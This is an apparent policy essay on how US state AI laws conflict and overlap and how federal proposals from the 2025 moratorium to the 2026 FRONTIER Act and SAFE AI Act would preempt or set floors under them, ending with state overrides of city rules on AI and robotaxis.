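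Some state AI laws force a company to offer different products in different places. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, while Utah allows mental-health chatbots that meet certain conditions, such as telling users they are not human. A company can obey both laws by blocking users in Illinois, and the Associated Press reported in 2025 that the therapy app Ash had done so. The company loses customers and some people may lose help they wanted, but local choice is supposed to allow this. Blocking works only because the company can tell roughly where its users are.

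Texas and California came closer to imposing contradictory rules on social media. A 2021 Texas law forbids the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, while a 2024 California law required large platforms to block certain deceptive AI-made content about elections. If a court treated removing a faked video of a candidate as viewpoint discrimination, a platform might have had to remove the video for Californians and keep it up for Texans. Even then, it could have shown different content in each state. The conflict never arose in practice, because lawsuits delayed the Texas law and a federal judge struck down California's in August 2025.

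Companies would find it harder to comply with state laws that directly conflicted over training. If one state required models to refuse a kind of request and another required them to answer it, a company might be able to comply by using different filters in its apps in each state, but anyone who downloaded the model's weights could use it anywhere. The frontier laws have avoided this conflict by regulating what companies publish and report, and leaving model design to the companies.

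### Backup or scattered expertise

Several state laws can make people safer if one state's officials catch what another's miss. Suppose each of three state offices has a 30% chance of recognizing a serious warning in a company's report. If they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A single national office would have to be more than twice as likely as each state office to recognize the warning to do better.

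The three offices would be reading the same text, so they would tend to miss the same things. The laws also have the same gaps. If thieves stole a model's weights and nobody was killed or hurt, the theft alone would not be a reportable incident in any of the three states, even though it might be extremely dangerous. Copying another state's law makes compliance cheaper, but it removes much of the protection that separate laws might give against a badly drafted definition.

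Separate enforcement offers a better kind of backup. Many leading developers have their headquarters in California, and an attorney general there might hesitate to sue a major employer. New York and Illinois would risk less by suing. Their laws would remain in force if California weakened its own, as Colorado did with its law on automated decisions. Californians will also benefit from Illinois's public audit reports. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

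However, the reports go to offices with little experience of AI. Two are emergency agencies and the third is part of a financial regulator. New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of running their programs, which should help them hire, but all three states will be looking for the same few specialists. During an emergency, the developer's experts would also be answering questions from several governments while trying to contain the model.

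Differing state laws could also keep incident information from passing between states. New York's office may share incident reports with any government body it chooses. California and Illinois list the recipients, which include the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, and it is unclear whether that covers agencies in other states. Each state will also publish yearly incident figures with company names removed. By 2029, when Illinois's first report is due, the same incident could appear in all three states' figures, and readers could not tell whether it was one event or three.

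These problems are easier to fix than the gaps the laws share. The states could agree on one form and one address for incident reports, and number each incident so that nobody counts it twice. California and Illinois could also let other states' regulators see the reports.

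## What a federal override would change

California, New York and Illinois could agree on a shared incident form, but developers would still have to follow three laws. Congress could replace all three with one. The White House and some members of Congress have been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. Their earliest proposals would have blocked nearly all state AI rules without replacing them, while the leading bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force.

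### What can displace a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace a state law by passing a statute. The statute usually has a clause describing the state laws it overrides. Without one, courts may still find an override if nobody can obey both laws, or if federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave the states no room. Courts tend to define such subjects narrowly. Bullock notes that they held the Atomic Energy Act displaced state rules on building and operating nuclear plants but left many other state laws about the plants in force.

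An executive order can't cancel a state law. It instructs federal agencies, which can override state law only with powers that Congress has given them. Without such a statute, a president has to act indirectly, by suing a state or threatening to withhold its federal funding.

In a lawsuit, the government must convince a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. The White House complains that some state AI laws regulate beyond the state's borders, which suggests an argument that they unduly burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made it harder to win with that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The decision let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although almost all the farms that had to change were in other states. A California developer challenging New York's safety law would be in much the same position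 as an Iowa pig farmer challenging California's ban. In the Colorado case, the Justice Department did not make that argument.

Congress can attach conditions to grants, within limits. The Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but ruled in 2012 that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money was coercive. Congress wrote the condition in both cases. A president has a weaker legal basis for adding conditions to money that Congress has already granted, and courts blocked several such attempts in disputes over immigration enforcement.

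### From the moratorium to pressure on the states

The 2025 moratorium began as a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state or local law on AI. The House passed it in May as part of a budget bill. In the Senate, its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted laws that treat AI the same as anything else, and made it a condition of new federal broadband grants. The Senate still voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill.

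In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill. Members of Congress objected in a letter that it would restrict local governments as well as states (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), and the defense bill passed without it. Both attempts used bills that Congress was very likely to pass anyway. An ordinary bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Bullock calculated that Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats.

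Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws would lose access to whatever remained of their share of a $42 billion broadband program after they had paid for building networks. The order also asked for draft legislation, which led to the March 2026 framework. The framework only makes recommendations, so it doesn't displace any state laws.

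MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* described direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah as another of the administration's main tactics. Pressure can work where a lawsuit would fail. Doug Fiefia's safety bill died in Utah without any judge considering whether the state had the power to pass it. Threats to funding work similarly, since a legislature unsure of winning in court may drop a bill to protect its broadband money.

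The administration has also controlled models nationwide without a new statute and without displacing any state law. It did so through June's voluntary testing program and the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

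Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced state rules with federal ones. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, more than six times its operating budget, and the power to write regulations. Frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

The draft would have barred states for three years from applying any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

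The scope of the phrase "specifically regulating" is open to argument because no earlier federal law had used it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expected courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court had done so in the slaughterhouse case, after California tried to enforce its stricter rule by banning the sale of meat produced in violation of it.

| State or local rule | Likely effect of the June draft |
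|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Almost certainly displaced, in Bullock's view |
| California's law requiring developers to describe their training data | Almost certainly displaced, in Bullock's view |
| Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly displaced, in Bullock's view |
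| Child-safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Unclear, because some companies could comply only by changing how they train a model |
| General laws on fraud or discrimination | Spared |
| A city's rules for its own police cameras | Probably spared, because they concern use |

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws like Illinois's. But the draft's definition of development suggests that it would, because it included testing a model and deciding whether to release it, and a safety framework largely describes how a company does both.

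Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". State laws are not strictly a floor, because other states need not match them, but "federal ceiling" is accurate. On development, the draft was a "unitary federal choice" of the kind Buzbee criticized, because states could not have kept even a rule identical to the federal one.

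Bullock thought the federal rules would work better than the state laws they replaced. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expected the auditors to compete by giving clients as little trouble as possible. The Illinois law does not explicitly let any agency write detailed rules to prevent this, whereas the federal rules would have let CAISI license auditors and revoke their licenses. Federal officials could also have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that Bullock called "barebones", and California has no realistic way to demand more.

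Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good. The biggest loss would have been the laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI becomes more capable and its dangers harder to deny.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It would have stopped states and cities from imposing their own transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the targets. The bill would not have affected laws protecting minors, rules on how people use AI, or a state's decisions about its own purchases.

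This change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *ICYMI*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably have survived, because they fall outside the three areas.

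In most other respects the bill was stricter than the laws it would have replaced. It counted the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which none of the three states does. Fines could have reached $1 million for each day of a violation. The largest developers would have needed a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, while Illinois's auditors will check mainly whether a company followed its own framework. The commerce secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

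State officials would have kept a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could have signed up to receive the developers' reports and sued over violations, though not while the US attorney general was suing over the same violations. This would have preserved some of the protection of separate enforcement, which lets one government act if another hesitates.

The weakest part of the bill was the changeover from state to federal rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gave large developers a year from enactment to register. The largest had to hire a licensed outside assessor, but their deadline was a year after the government first licensed one with room to take on the work, and officials had 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the president had signed the bill on January 1, 2027, and the first such license had come a year later, the largest developers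 would have had until January 2029 to hire an assessor. If the ban on state duties had applied from the day of signing, it would have canceled Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, before any federal assessor had to begin work.

AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked the sponsors to make sure that state laws did not lapse before their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, another release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. One clause could have prevented this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

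Parshall (2026), in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, pointed out the related flaw that nothing in the bill tied the ban on state laws to the federal duties. If companies persuaded a court that forcing them to publish safety documents violated their free speech rights, the federal requirement would disappear and the states would still be unable to enforce their own. Because the July bill had dropped the three-year limit, that gap could have lasted until Congress acted again. Parshall also noted that the bill gave the new federal office no money, which would have made delays more likely.

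### The proposals in December 2026

None of these bills has come close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals and finds that none of the three would displace stronger state laws.

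| Proposal | Floor or ceiling | Would state laws lapse before federal duties begin? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ceiling on nearly all AI rules | Yes, and no federal duties would follow |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Ceiling on model development for three years | Probably, for audits, because CAISI had to write the rules first |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling on three areas of catastrophic risk | Possibly; AVERI asked for a guarantee that they would not |
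| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Floor | No, where the state law is stronger |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Floor | No, where the state law is stronger |
| SAFE AI Act draft, Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Floor | No, where the state law is stronger; most federal duties would take 18 months to start |

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set safety standards that models must meet. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so it leaves the most for states to add.

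If federal law sets only a minimum standard, a slow federal start does much less damage. During the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait, the laws in California, New York and Illinois would stay in force, and developers covered by them would have to keep publishing their frameworks. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the Act's biggest problem, and for people in most states it would be.

Dropping the override may cost the bills Republican votes. Obernolte led the July bill with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised one, although the two were still talking in early December. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, Maloy. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027. Democrats take control in January, according to Hashim and colleagues, but a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has called for a "minimally burdensome" standard.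 Jung argued in June that overriding state laws would take bipartisan compromise, and the same is true of setting a federal minimum.

Other drafts could bring back a ceiling on state rules. The full title of a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes the aim of eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos", though the draft would also require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users (*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn). Anthropic circulated its own draft to lawmakers in the fall. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later.

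### How much state law should Congress displace?

Bullock's case for narrow preemption is mostly historical. American electricity companies at first served only customers within a few miles of the plant, so cities regulated them. After alternating current let them serve distant customers, states began to take over regulation in 1907. Congress took charge of interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to regulate them. Nobody in the 1880s could have planned this division of authority, because the long-distance grid did not exist. Similarly, a few years after the airplane was invented, nobody could have decided who should regulate airport noise, because there were no busy airports or jets.

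Bullock concludes from this history that Congress should decide on its own policy first, then displace only the state laws that policy replaces. Under this approach, a federal law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks would override state laws on safety frameworks but not state rules for self-driving cars. The July FRONTIER Act came close to this approach, and Bullock, who had opposed the June draft, called the July act the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced.

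The main difficulty with this approach is that it is slow. Dividing authority over electricity took about fifty years, while AI companies now release new models every few months. Bullock concedes that a polarized Congress may find it harder to legislate piece by piece than it did in the twentieth century, and that rules written too early can become hard to change. If Congress acts only once a decade, people could live under a bad state law for years while waiting for the right moment to override it.

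This gives supporters of broad preemption a better argument than the number of state bills. They can add that a narrow override is easy to get around. If Congress displaced only state laws on safety frameworks, a state could put similar pressure on developers through new liability rules or a child-safety law that in effect required them to retrain their models. Bullock agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, because that work is interstate commerce and federal agencies have far more expertise than any state.

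If courts took the approach they took to slaughterhouses, a state could not evade a narrow override by giving a forbidden duty a new name. The states would keep mostly duties that the federal law does not cover, such as protecting children from chatbots. A broader override that displaced those duties too would leave nobody enforcing them.

Broad overrides also tend to come with large federal regulatory systems. States may not set requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews many of those devices before doctors can use them. The March framework proposes nothing comparable for AI. A supporter of broad preemption must therefore either accept much heavier federal regulation or argue that nobody should regulate these subjects. The Airline Deregulation Act is a precedent for the second position, but Congress passed it after decades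 of experience with airlines.

### When states override their cities

States that object to a federal override often override their own cities' rules. California overrides local AI rules only on frontier developers' "management of catastrophic risk". Bullock recommends this kind of override, in which the state replaces local rules with its own on the same subject. It also takes little power from cities, which have almost no control over AI development.

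Texas went much further. Its 2025 AI law, which took effect in January 2026, overrides any local ordinance, resolution or rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems", the subject cities know most about. The law puts fairly little in their place. It bans developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating, and requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

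The Texas clause does not distinguish between a city's rules for private companies and its rules for its own departments. The law's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover software that reads license plates. Someone could therefore argue that El Paso's council had no power to require its approval before officials installed more readers. A court might well decide that a city choosing its own equipment is acting as a customer, not a regulator. The governor had also moved against the cameras, so the state had little reason to raise the issue. But a different governor could use the clause to defend a police department against its council.

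The White House often complains about a patchwork of state AI laws. In Texas, Bell made the same complaint about local rules in *An Act relating to state preemption of certain municipal and county regulation*, which proposed a finding that they had produced "a patchwork of regulations" across the state. If Congress had passed the June draft, the federal law would have overridden parts of Texas's AI law for the same reason Texas gives for overriding its cities' rules.

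Self-driving taxis show what can happen when a state decides over a city's objections. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had asked for more caution, and the fire department had recorded dozens of times driverless cars had gotten in the way of its crews. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck answering a call, and the state's motor vehicle department asked the company to halve its fleet.

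San Francisco had spotted a real problem before the state acted on it, though the state's suspension of Cruise that October followed a different kind of accident. The state eventually responded to the firefighters' complaint in its 2024 law on driverless cars' traffic violations, which also requires companies to move their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official request.

Texas cities have had no power to regulate self-driving cars since 2017. When companies began running driverless taxis in Austin, the city could collect complaints and pass them on. In 2025 the legislature required companies that carry passengers without a driver to get state authorization, but gave cities no say in the decision.

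States have a good reason to control the basic permit. The San Francisco Bay Area has 101 cities and towns, and a robotaxi that needed approval from each could hardly cross the region. That reason does not apply to everything a city might want to decide, such as where the cars may pick people up or how they must behave near a fire station. A 2024 bill in the California legislature would have given cities some authority over robotaxis, but it failed.
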